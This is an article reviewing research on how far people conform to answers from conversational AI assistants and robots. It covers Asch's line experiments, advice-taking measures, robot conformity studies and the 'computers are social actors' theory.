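# Conformity of users to answers from humanlike conversational AI assistants

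## What conformity is and how experiments measure it

Conformity is changing one's answer towards that of another person, a group or a machine after learning what that answer is. Social psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, mostly as a response to other people. Users can also conform to a conversational assistant, an AI system that answers questions in spoken or written dialogue. Many assistants now have natural voices, first names and a chatty way of writing. Researchers disagree about whether such humanlike features make users conform more, and the answer depends partly on how they measure conformity.

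Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Australia. A player correctly picks Canberra, the assistant replies that it is not so sure and that Sydney seems more likely, and the player changes her answer to Sydney. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) studied this kind of situation in *Trust Me on This One*. People took a general knowledge quiz with an assistant whose advice was designed to sway them, and the researchers counted how often they changed an answer afterwards. This count doesn't show why they changed it. The player in the example may have taken the reply as evidence about Australia, felt awkward about insisting, or been so unsure from the start that she would have changed her mind on any second look.

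### Asch's line experiment

Most of this research builds on the work of Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. Earlier experimenters had asked students for their preferences, told them what a majority or some authority thought, and then asked again. The students usually changed their answers. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) doubted that this proved much, since the students might have been saying what they thought a good subject should say. He instead chose a question whose correct answer was plain to see and had the rest of the group give a wrong one.

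*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure in detail. Seven to nine male students sat in two rows in a classroom. All but one were confederates, whom the experimenter had briefed and rehearsed. The remaining student believed that he had joined a test of visual judgement. The confederates left him the last seat but one, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. The experimenter put up two cards, one showing a vertical line and the other showing three lines numbered 1 to 3. The task was to say which of the three matched the line on the first card, and the students called out their answers in order of seating.

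Each session lasted about 20 minutes and had 18 comparisons, nine sets of lines shown twice. The confederates answered correctly on six, including the first two, to appear trustworthy. On each of the other twelve, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They spoke firmly but did not argue, and they avoided looking at the subject. The experimenter wrote down every answer without showing surprise.

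People rarely get these comparisons wrong on their own. When Asch had 37 students write down their answers without knowing anyone else's, 0.7% of the answers were wrong. Among the 123 other students, who faced a unanimous group, 36.8% of answers were wrong. That is an average of about 4.4 wrong answers out of twelve, but students varied widely. The median student went with the group three times, and six students did so all twelve times. Twenty-nine made no errors on the critical trials, so 76% conformed at least once, a share often reported as 75%.

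Later writers give the overall rate as either 32% or 37%, and both figures come from Asch. A catalogue note on Asch (1951), *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments*, records that 68% of answers were correct, which leaves 32% that followed the group. It also records that 26% of participants never went along with the group. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, describe that chapter as the first results of the programme that the 1956 monograph reports in full. The 36.8% figure appears in both the 1955 article and the monograph and is based on all 123 students, so it is the better one to quote. By either figure, more than three in five critical answers were correct, and Asch stressed that the lines influenced answers more than the group did.

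He also varied the number of opponents, and the results in the 1955 article run as follows.

| Opponents | Wrong answers on critical trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 35.2% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 9 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

The top row is the relevant one because an assistant is usually a single opponent. Asch did test a single confederate, although Schreuter and colleagues write that he did not. The confederate had almost no effect, with subjects averaging fewer than 0.5 wrong answers over twelve trials. That result gives little reason to expect much influence from an assistant. If one assistant sways people much more than one classmate did, the cause is probably something other than group pressure. Quiz questions are harder than Asch's line comparisons, and users may believe an assistant has relevant knowledge, which Asch's students had no reason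 to believe of a classmate.

Once the majority had three members, its unanimity mattered more than its size. When Asch gave the subject one partner who answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their former rate. Even a dissenter who always chose a line further off than the majority's brought errors down to 9%. In one series, 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent while they had a partner, but when the partner joined the majority after six trials, the subjects gave in about as often as people who had never had support. Errors rose less if the partner left the room with an excuse instead. Asch also tried to find an error so glaring that everybody would reject it, but some people still went along with the majority when it was off by seven inches.

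Later experiments found the same effect at a somewhat lower rate. Bond and Smith pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants, and found a mean error rate of 29%, with a range of 0% to 60% across experiments. Strict replications of the 1956 procedure averaged 25%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and people in collectivist countries conformed more than people in individualist ones. Bond and Smith excluded experiments with only one opponent, so their averages can't be applied to a lone adviser.

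*The power of social influence* reports a more recent replication, which Franzen and Mader ran in Bern in 2021. Each participant answered alongside five confederates, and there were 202 valid cases. Participants answered wrongly on 33% of critical trials, and on 25% when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. The same participants then answered five political questions. The share who said yes differed by an average of 38 percentage points between those whose confederates all said yes and those whose confederates all said no. Franzen and Mader call their 33% a perfect replication, which is a little generous because six of their ten comparisons used lines that differed only slightly, so some errors may reflect real doubt about the lines. But the effect persisted with payment, so it is hard to dismiss as politeness towards the experimenter.

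### Evidence and approval

Asch interviewed every subject after the session. Among those who yielded most, some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right, and some did not want to spoil the results. Many went along even though they suspected an optical illusion or thought the group was just following its first speaker. Some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. All of those who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to count changed answers rather than rely on self-reports.

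*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two kinds of conformity, and researchers still use the distinction. In informational conformity, a person takes someone else's answer as evidence of what is correct. In normative conformity, a person goes along with others to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately believe. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person may say things they don't believe in order to fit in, or may accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to please the opponent.

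To distinguish between them, Deutsch and Gerard ran versions of the line task with 101 students. Each student judged two series of 18 comparisons, and the group's answer was wrong in 24 of the 36. Students who sat face to face with three confederates gave the group's wrong answer 7.1 times on average. In an anonymous version, where partitions separated the students, they answered by pressing a button and saw the supposed answers of the others as lights on a panel. They made 5.9 such errors on average. In another version with partitions, the experimenters told the students that they formed a team and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. The average rose to 12.5, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students in that version mentioned feeling obliged to the others, while nobody in the anonymous version without teams did.

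Anonymity alone therefore made only a modest difference. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this partly to their set-up, because some students had not realised that the others could not identify them. Bond and Smith later found no significant effect of whether the majority would learn the participant's answer, although only 14 of the 133 experiments they analysed had kept it private. Even behind partitions, Deutsch and Gerard's students made more errors than people who judged alone, which led the researchers to conclude that the students were treating the others' answers as information.

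They also saw that this could apply to machines. Somebody who judges which of two lines is longer, and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives the opposite result, may well change her mind. In their view, such influence is normative only in a very roundabout way, if at all. The same reasoning is a sensible starting point for assistants. A user doesn't risk a friendship by contradicting software, so conformity to it should be mainly informational. However, humanlike cues such as a warm voice or a name might make users want the assistant's approval, which would add some normative influence.

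People conform more when they are uncertain. In one of the two series, Deutsch and Gerard removed the lines before anyone answered, and students made slightly more errors from memory (2.6 on average) than with the lines in view (2.2). Students who began with the memory series also made more errors across both series than those who began with the lines in view (5.7 against 4.1), perhaps because giving in once made it easier to give in again. A general knowledge quiz is closer to the memory series, and often much harder.

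In 1958 the psychologist Herbert Kelman proposed another classification of social influence, based on what a person gets out of accepting it. As Schreuter and colleagues summarise it, compliance means going along to gain approval or avoid rejection, possibly while privately keeping one's own view. Identification means accepting influence from somebody one likes and respects, to maintain a satisfying relationship. Internalization means coming to agree inwardly with a credible source. Compliance is close to normative conformity and internalization overlaps with informational conformity, but identification has no close counterpart in Deutsch and Gerard's classification. Schreuter and colleagues think compliance matters more among people than with machines, which seems right. Identification may still matter with assistants, because it depends on liking the source and designers work hard to make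 assistants likeable.

Compliance should disappear once people can answer in private, whereas an internalized answer should persist in a later test without the assistant. An experiment that records only immediate changes in people's answers cannot distinguish the two.

### Persuasion, trust and over-reliance

Several other research traditions, including persuasion research, study nearly the same behaviour under different names. Persuasion works through a message, whereas conformity requires no argument; Asch's confederates only called out numbers. In the usual persuasion experiment, as described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a language model that the researchers have prompted to change their minds, and rate the statement again. Assistants tend to give an answer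 and reasons for it together, so most experiments with them mix persuasion and conformity. To separate the two, Jones and colleagues ran one experiment in which some participants had a conversation and others saw only a line giving the assistant's answer.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers often measure it by asking users how much they trust an assistant. It does not always match behaviour. Users who think highly of an assistant may still keep their own answer because they are certain of it, and someone with no idea of the answer may copy the assistant's despite distrusting it.

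Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong and one's own answer, or a check, would have been better. Asch's design is a poor guide to over-reliance because he counted conformity only where the group was wrong, so every conforming answer in his data is also a mistake. Assistants are often right, and a user who replaces a wrong answer with the assistant's correct one has conformed and benefited. A measure that combines this case with the Canberra case is of little use for judging whether people use assistants sensibly.

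### The adviser experiment

Experimenters can distinguish these cases by having a person answer a question alone, receive advice, and answer again. Psychologists call this design the judge-advisor system and used it with human advisers long before anyone tried it with AI.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran an online experiment with 348 people. In one task, participants read a short profile with items such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI prediction with a short explanation, selected the items the explanation had relied on to show that they had read it, and gave their final prediction and confidence. Tsuchiya and Baba used AI models that were right on exactly 70% of the cases, and chose tasks on which unaided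 people score between 60% and 70%. Because the AI and unaided people are so close in accuracy, participants gain little by always copying the AI or always ignoring it, so the interesting question is whether they can tell when to follow it.

Jones and colleagues adapted the design to chat. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from 0% to 100%. The researchers then picked five of the questions for each participant to discuss with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answer again. The researchers chose which answer the assistant argued for, so they could make the assistant right every time, half the time or never.

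Asch's subjects never committed themselves to an answer before they heard the group, so he could detect conformity only by comparing them with other people. The adviser experiment uses each participant's own first answer as the comparison. This is more sensitive, but asking for a first answer may make people more resistant to influence. In some of Deutsch and Gerard's conditions, students wrote down their own judgement before they saw anyone else's. Among students behind partitions, this cut average errors from 5.9 to 1.4, even when they did not sign the sheet and knew that nobody would collect it. When they wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it clean after every trial, the average was 3.9. These were small groups of 11 to 13 students judging lines, so the size of the effect may not carry over to quizzes. But many users ask an assistant a question before they have formed any view, and adviser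 experiments may understate how far such users follow its answer.

The plainest measure of conformity in this design is the switch rate:

switch rate = cases in which the person adopts the adviser's answer ÷ cases in which the person first disagreed with the adviser

Questions on which the two agreed from the start drop out, since there was nothing to change. For numerical answers, where people can move part of the way, researchers use the weight of advice:

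weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a tower is 200 metres high, hears 300 from the assistant and settles on 225 has moved 25 of the 100 metres towards the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.25. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway towards it, and 1 that they adopted it fully. The ratio is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it becomes unstable when the two are close. With a first guess of 298 metres and advice of 300, raising the guess by three metres gives a weight of 1.5.

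Neither measure shows whether following the advice was a good idea. For that one has to know the correct answer and split the disagreements by who was right. RAIR, short for relative AI reliance, covers the cases where the user was wrong and the AI right, and RSR, relative self-reliance, those where the user was right and the AI wrong:

RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases with the user wrong and the AI right

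RSR = right first answers kept ÷ cases with the user right and the AI wrong

Someone who always copies the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. The ideal score is 1 on both, which requires the ability to recognise bad advice, not just a general willingness or reluctance to follow the AI.

### A worked example

Suppose a user disagrees with an AI on ten questions with two options each, so exactly one side is right each time. The AI is right on six questions, and the user switches to its answer on five of them. The user is right on the other four but switches on three of them.

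| | Cases | User switches | User keeps first answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, user wrong | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| AI wrong, user right | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The switch rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. RAIR is 5 ÷ 6, about 0.83, and RSR is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. The user had four correct answers out of ten before the advice and six afterwards. However, she also gave up three of her four initially correct answers, which is over-reliance. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see the improvement and miss the over-reliance.

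The user would also have got six answers right by copying the AI on all ten questions. She kept her own answer over the AI's twice, once when she was right and once when she was wrong, so choosing when to follow it did not raise her score.

If she could not tell good advice from bad, her best policy was to copy the AI throughout, because six correct answers out of ten is better than four. Whether she is to blame for the three lost answers depends on whether she could have known better, by trusting what she knew or by looking them up. This is also why researchers care about calibration, the match between how much a person relies on an adviser and how often that adviser is right. A switch rate of 0.80 looks reasonable if the assistant is right in nearly all disagreements, but reckless if it is wrong in most of them.

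RSR rests on only four cases in this example, so one more switch would have lowered it from 0.25 to 0. Good assistants make such small samples more likely, because they are seldom wrong when the user is right. Researchers get around this by planting wrong advice, but the assistant then errs more often than the ones people use at home.

### Chance and the control group

Some switches have nothing to do with the advice. A person who guessed the first time may simply guess differently the second time. For a question with two options, a simple model puts a number on this. Let c be the person's confidence, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Suppose that when she answers again she sticks to her answer with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin. Half of the coin tosses land on the other option, so

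chance switch rate = (1 − c) ÷ 2

Without an assistant, a user who is purely guessing changes her answer half the time, one with a confidence of 0.6 changes it 20% of the time, and one who is certain never changes it. If the user in the example had an average confidence of 0.6, we would expect her to switch twice in ten answers without any advice, so six of her eight switches can be attributed to the assistant. Jones and colleagues likewise tested whether their assistants' success rate exceeded chance, rather than counting every changed answer as a success.

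The formula's weakness is that it relies on people's confidence being accurate. When Jones and colleagues tested their 30 deliberately tricky questions on 90 students, average confidence was 64% and average accuracy was 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. If the students had known the answer 64% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, they would have got 82% right. People who misjudge their own knowledge by that much may also waver more or less than (1 − c) ÷ 2 predicts.

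A control group shows how many answers people change without advice. Its members answer the same questions, spend as long on something neutral as the others spend with the assistant, and then answer again. They have to be asked twice because the second request can itself change answers. Many people will take it as a hint that they were wrong, and a second look sometimes reveals a real mistake. This could explain part of the improvement from four right answers to six in the example. The control group mattered less in Asch's experiment, because students who judged the lines alone made errors only 0.7% of the time, so nearly every error in the group sessions must have come from the group. Quiz players are far less sure of their answers and will change a fair number of them without advice. A researcher without a control group would attribute all of those changes to the assistant.

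## Asch's experiment repeated with robots

In the 2010s researchers began to replace the human confederates in Asch's experiment with robots. A robot gives its scripted wrong answer in the same way to every participant, and comparing robots with human confederates can show how much conformity depends on the others being people. The robots could not hold an open conversation, and most of the experiments predate assistants built on large language models, so they are best read as the history of a method that researchers later applied to voice assistants and chatbots.

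Replacing classmates with robots should weaken normative conformity. Asch's students could assume that a classmate's eyes were about as good as their own, but participants don't know how well a robot sees, since its camera might be much better or much worse than their eyes. Each research team also made different choices about the robots' bodies, voices and number, whether participants answered aloud, and whether the task had an obvious answer.

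### Robots that judge lines

*A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) compared a group of robots with a group of people and found that participants conformed only to the people. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) gives detailed figures for the same design. The two papers share a team and probably their participants, so they are better counted as one result.

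Beckner and colleagues recruited 78 students in New Zealand: 23 sat with four human confederates, 19 sat with four Naos (small humanoid robots, 58 cm tall), and the rest answered alone. Each Nao wore a different outfit and played the recorded voice of one of the human confederates, so the two groups sounded alike. In one task, participants compared lines, as in Asch's experiment. In the other, group members took turns reading out a different verb and giving its past tense, with the participant last. The confederates always used the regular ending, even where it is plainly wrong, as in "runned". The table shows the share of verbs to which participants then added the regular ending.

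| | Alone | With four robots | With four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs with only an irregular past tense | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Verbs with two accepted forms ("dived", "dove") | 39% | 43% | 59% |

The small differences between the first two columns were not statistically significant. On the easy lines, participants made errors on 2% of trials when alone and 1% with the robots. The robots clearly had less influence than the people, but the study was too small to rule out a modest influence. In its statistical model, the effect of robots was 0.59 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.84, while the effect of people was 3.88.

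Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, followed Asch's procedure more closely. Sixty British adults did the task alone, with three human confederates or with three Nao robots. To make the robots seem like individuals, the researchers named them Snap, Crackle and Pop, gave them different voices and eye colours, and had them blink and sometimes look at the participant after answering. The human confederates made participants less accurate on the critical trials, and 83% of the wrong answers in that group matched the confederates'. The robots had no such effect, and accuracy with them was, if anything, slightly higher than alone. The procedure itself evidently worked, since the human confederates produced conformity in the same room with the same lines.

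The team then repeated the experiment with 43 children aged seven to nine at their school, and this time the robots had an effect. The University of Plymouth's web page *Robotics research Tony Belpaeme* gives the children's scores as 87% alone and 75% with the robots. Accuracy fell only on the trials where the robots were wrong, so the children were not just distracted. Of the children's wrong answers on those trials, 74% matched the robots'. If the scores are for those trials, the children followed the robots on about 19% of them (0.25 × 0.74). Bruce Bower misread the 74% figure in *Science News* when he wrote that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers.

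Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, used a larger group of six tabletop robots and lines that differed by only 1 to 3 millimetres. Twenty people each did the task three times: alone, after robots that spoke in turn, and after robots that spoke in unison. They felt more pressure when the robots spoke in unison. They also made more errors than when alone, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Shiomi and Hagita compared the rate of conformity only between the two robot conditions. Their result suggests that speaking in unison added little, but leaves open whether the robots swayed anyone in the first place. Later papers still often cite the experiment as a failure to find conformity.

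*Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect* (Shiomi and Hagita, 2019) describes a second experiment, which assigned 54 people to groups with two, four or six robots. People followed six robots more often than two or four, whereas Asch's human majorities gained little influence beyond three members. Women followed the robots more than men did. They were also less confident in their own answers, which fits informational conformity. Nobody in this experiment answered alone, so the researchers could rank the group sizes but could not tell how many of the answers that matched the robots' were ordinary mistakes between lines of very similar length.

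An online experiment by Elson, Derrick and Merino (2022) suggests more conformity among adults. According to the summary in *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023), 119 people aged 19 to 24 judged lines in a simulated video call with seven Naos, and 52.1% did not conform, compared with 26% in Asch's 1951 experiment. Nearly half conformed at least once, which is hard to explain by carelessness, because at the error rate of Asch's students who worked alone, only about one person in eight would make any mistakes in 18 trials. The lines may have been harder to judge on a home screen, though.

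### Robots in a guessing game

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that people had not conformed to robots in earlier experiments because the robots' answers were obviously false. They replaced Asch's lines with a version of the card game Dixit, in which a player sees a word, such as "irony", and picks the best match from six whimsical drawings. Several drawings are usually plausible, and a "game master" robot later announces which one counts as correct.

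Thirty people played 20 rounds each with three MyKeepons, 15 cm tall foam robots shaped like snowmen. Everyone made a first choice on a tablet and then a final one. Before the final choice, half of the participants saw how many players had picked each card, and the other half saw only the cards. In six critical rounds, all three robots picked the same plausible card, which was always different from the participant's. The robots stayed silent in these rounds so that they could not persuade anyone by talking.

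Participants who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' card in 26 of 90 critical rounds (28.9%), compared with 5 of 90 (5.6%) in the control group. Each group had 15 people, who played six critical rounds each. Ten of those who saw the robots' choices switched at least once, as did three in the control group. Salomons and colleagues compare their 29% with Asch's 37%, but the similarity means little because Asch's students denied what they could see, while these players revised a guess.

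The players seem to have mostly treated the robots' choices as information. When the researchers asked whether and why they had changed answers because of the robots, 69% of those who had seen the choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the wisdom of a majority, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. However, players who reported feeling more pressure when asked about it separately had also switched more often, so some normative influence may have affected them too. The first choices appeared on the screen without names, but when three marks were on one card and one on another, everybody could work out who the dissenter was, and the final choices appeared with names.

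Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, used a similar two-step procedure for a task about human values. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University looked at sets of pictures and chose which of two keywords described each set better. The team had tested the sets on 60 other people and kept those that both keywords described about equally well. After the participant's first choice, two Furhats (robot heads with projected faces) each announced an answer, and the participant then confirmed or changed the choice.

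When both robots disagreed with participants, they switched their answers in 22.7% of cases (15 of 66), compared with 1% to 3% when one robot disagreed and the other agreed with them. They also took more than a second longer to answer when both robots disagreed than when only one did. One robot talked about pictures in terms of human experience, while the other described only how they looked. The researchers had expected the first robot to have more influence. Most participants noticed the difference, but it didn't affect whose answers they followed.

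### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing their main results explains little. The next table shows which comparisons each experiment allows.

| Experiment | Robots | Task | Human group for comparison | People without the robots' answers | Did adults follow the robots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckner and colleagues | 4 Naos | Clear and ambiguous | Yes | Yes | Not detectably |
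| Vollmer and colleagues | 3 Naos | Clear | Adults only | Yes | Not detectably |
| Shiomi and Hagita, 2016 | 6 Sotas | Ambiguous | No | Yes, for errors only | Unclear |
| Shiomi and Hagita, 2019 | 2, 4 or 6 Sotas | Ambiguous | No | No | More with six |
| Salomons and colleagues | 3 MyKeepons | Ambiguous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pusceddu and colleagues | 2 Furhats | Ambiguous | No | No | Yes, if both disagreed |

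Task ambiguity is the most popular explanation, and some of the evidence supports it. In one critical round of the card game, every participant chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado for the word "control", and nobody switched. *Under Pressure* (Hertz and Wiese, 2018) examined the same issue by varying the type of task and how humanlike the members of a computer or robot group were. *Mind in the Machine* (Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues, 2018) concludes from earlier work that difficulty and believed competence raise conformity, and that they matter more than whether the other party is a computer, a robot or a person.

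But Beckner and colleagues varied ambiguity within a single experiment, with the same robots and participants, and the robots were no more influential when the verbs were ambiguous. Participants added the regular ending to more of the ambiguous verbs, but they also did so when alone. The type of ambiguity may matter. Native speakers who hesitate between "dived" and "dove" have no reason to think a robot knows better, whereas players of a card game with a hidden correct answer might think the robot knows it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pusceddu and colleagues' keywords had no correct answer either. It seems likely that ambiguity gives robots room to influence people but isn't enough on its own.

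The effect of believed competence is harder to study, because people judge competence partly by the answers they hear. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) avoided this problem by keeping the answers the same and changing only who supposedly gave them. Its 75 participants each completed 66 trials. In each trial, they saw two dots flash up, marked the distance between them on a touch screen, saw a partner's estimate and then gave a final one. They believed the partner was another participant, a computer or iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In fact, one algorithm produced all the partners' estimates, and nobody learned the correct distances.

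Influence, measured as the weight of advice, averaged 0.35 for the supposed robot, 0.26 for the computer and 0.23 for the person. The gap was widest at the start, when participants had little but their prior beliefs to go on, and narrowed as they saw more estimates. Participants who rated the robot or computer as more accurate relative to themselves followed it more, but their ratings of the human partner did not predict how much they followed that partner. Zonca and colleagues take this as a sign that people follow machines for information and other people partly for social reasons.

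Their experiment is the cleanest test of prior beliefs among these studies, but only participants in the robot group met their partner beforehand. iCub greeted them, followed their faces with its gaze and pointed at its tablet as if ready to start, so some of its extra influence may have come from this introduction. All three groups followed their partner too little. The partner's errors were about half the size of the participants' own, yet participants gave the partner far less than half the weight and on average rated themselves as more accurate.

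**Visible errors** seemed to reduce conformity in the card game. After participants switched to the robots' card and it turned out to be right, they switched again in 55% of the next critical rounds. After a switch that turned out to be wrong, they did so in 29%, and 56% of the people who had been misled never followed the robots again. These percentages come from only 26 switches. The robots were also wrong in the same rounds for everyone, so the effect of their errors is hard to separate from the effect of particular words. In Elson and colleagues' video calls, too, conformity was highest in the first half of the session. The Naos in that study judged lines, so participants could see the errors without being told the correct answer.

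The correct line in Asch's task is obvious, so a robot's wrong answer is also evidence that it sees badly or is malfunctioning. The ambiguity of the task, the robot's believed competence and its visible errors all change together, and an experiment that uses only easy lines cannot separate them. The task is more informative about normative conformity. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, human confederates made the same blatant errors as the robots and still swayed people, so something other than accuracy must have mattered. The obvious candidate is a reluctance to stand out among other people, which adults seem to feel much less among small robots.

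Age may well make a difference, but the evidence is weaker than the title *Children conform, adults resist* implies. Vollmer and colleagues tested adults in a university laboratory and told them that the study compared vision in humans and robots. They tested children at school and called the task an "eye test". The researchers acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the adult who had brought the robots as much as to the robots themselves. The study also had no group of children with human peers, because children are difficult to train as confederates, so nobody knows whether the robots had more or less influence than classmates would have. Paul Harris, a Harvard psychologist whom Bower interviewed, added that it is unclear which of the robots' behaviours mattered, and asked whether better-tuned robots might eventually sway adults too.

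Qin and colleagues (2022) have since reported that robots can make adults conform. Their title, *Adults still can't resist*, is a reply to the earlier study. According to Bernotat and colleagues, adults in this experiment tended to conform when only one Nao was present, "as a minority", but Pusceddu and colleagues list the experiment among those with a group of robots. The difference matters because the pressure from one robot among several people is very different from the pressure from one robot alone with a participant. Either way, this result, along with those from the card game and the video calls, makes it hard to maintain that adults are immune.

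Small samples could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Most of the groups had between 15 and 25 people. Vollmer and colleagues calculated that their experiment with children had at least a 71% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). With about 20 people per group, the chance of detecting an effect half that size is only about one in four. If robots had a moderate influence on adults, most experiments like these would miss it, and the few that detected it would probably overestimate its size, which is roughly the pattern in the literature. The early results therefore support the claim that three small robots did not detectably sway adults on an easy task, but not the broader claim that adults resist robots.

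A larger experiment could settle more of this by having people and robots give the same answers on both clear and ambiguous items, each with and without feedback, and by including participants who hear no answers at all. It could also compare participants who answer in front of the robots with participants whose answers the robots supposedly never learn. That would be the most direct test of normative conformity, and none of these experiments included it. In 2023, Bernotat and colleagues published a plan, without results, for part of such a design, with one or three confederates that are either people or industrial robot arms. It would separate the effect of the number of confederates from the effect of their kind, but it would not test ambiguity because all its lines have an obvious answer.

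### From a group of robots to a single assistant

Most conversational assistants have no body and speak alone, so they lack the unanimous group that gave Asch's confederates their power. The experiments with three or more robots therefore provide little direct evidence about them. The same is true of the 1% to 3% switch rates that Pusceddu and colleagues found when only one robot disagreed. The second robot had sided with the participant, much like the partner who made Asch's subjects so much more independent. A user contradicted by a single assistant has no such ally, so the assistant could have more influence than those rates suggest.

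Lefkeli and colleagues tested a robot on its own. Forty-nine students chose between clothing designs, or between two price tags to find the larger discount, and a small toy-like robot called Cozmo suggested the option they hadn't chosen on seven of ten trials. Students changed their minds about clothes more often when Cozmo displayed emotions, but the trend was in the opposite direction for price tags. This is weak evidence, because the study had no group without suggestions and the effect on clothing choices disappeared in a later analysis of 34 students that accounted for their prior expectations of robots. Still, the results raise the possibility that displaying emotions makes a machine more persuasive in matters of taste but has no effect, or even makes it less persuasive, in matters of fact.

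The closest match to an assistant is the computer in Zonca and colleagues' experiment. It had no face or voice, it gave its estimates alone, and participants knew nothing about how it worked. They still moved about a quarter of the way towards its estimates, as far as they moved towards another person's, within the margin of error, so a body is evidently not necessary for influence. A human voice was not enough to produce influence, since Beckner and colleagues' Naos spoke with recorded human voices and swayed hardly anyone, while the silent MyKeepons did sway people.

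The questions people ask assistants are also more like the card game than Asch's line comparisons. Assistants usually give reasons for their answers, whereas these robots only announced a line, a card or a keyword.

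## Why a humanlike manner might make people defer

Human voices alone did not make the robots in Beckner and colleagues' study persuasive. If a natural voice, a name or a friendly tone makes users defer to an assistant, it must do so by changing something else, such as how much they think the assistant knows or how awkward they find it to disagree. Researchers have proposed four of these intermediate steps: social habit, credibility, identification and attributed mind. Others expect a humanlike manner to make users defer less.

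### Social habit

Most people have learned not to contradict others bluntly. A machine that uses language and takes turns may trigger the same habit, so that a user finds it easier to give way than to insist when the assistant disagrees, even if she doesn't believe it is human. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed this idea in the 1990s under the name "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called such responses mindless, meaning that people apply social rules without considering whether they fit. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people responded this way even when they said that computers didn't deserve social treatment.

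According to Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, the group took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. Their best-known experiment, from 1994, was about politeness. People usually judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. A desktop computer showed students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and displayed messages praising its own teaching. The students then rated the session, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The program called itself "this computer", never "I", and had no voice or face. On an index of positivity, ratings averaged 5.6 among students who stayed at the same computer and 4.5 among those who moved.

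These figures come from *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), which repeated the experiment with 132 people. This time both groups averaged 5.7. The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, while the margin of error in the new data allows a difference of at most about a third of a standard deviation. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty, since a computer that commented on one's performance was a strange experience in the early 1990s but no longer is. But the original study had only about ten students per group, so its result may also have been partly due to chance.

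Other re-tests gave mixed results. Heyselaar lists some that found social responses to a spoken navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, and others that found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Novelty doesn't explain this pattern well, since few people had used a chatbot in 2003. Heyselaar also mentions that participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data.

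Many researchers still accept the theory for newer machines. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats its core assumption as valid, with possible exceptions such as desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that it should hold for chatbots, because they are still an emerging technology and give stronger social cues than desktop computers do. If novelty is the main reason, any effect on conformity should fade as chatbots become ordinary. The paper also describes a revised version of the theory, in which people apply habits they learned from dealing with media rather than with other people.

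Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, measured changed answers, which are closer to conformity than politeness in a questionnaire is. They had 56 students rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a compass, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then saw a computer's ranking, exchanged typed remarks with the computer about every item, and ranked the items again. The program derived its ranking from the student's own by a fixed rule (if the student put an item second, the program put it fifth), so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement.

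Half of the students learned that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half learned that the experimenters would evaluate them individually. Within each half, some students belonged to a "blue team" with a "blue computer", while the others were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Students who shared an evaluation with the computer moved about 0.9 standard deviations closer to its ranking than the others did. The team label had no detectable effect.

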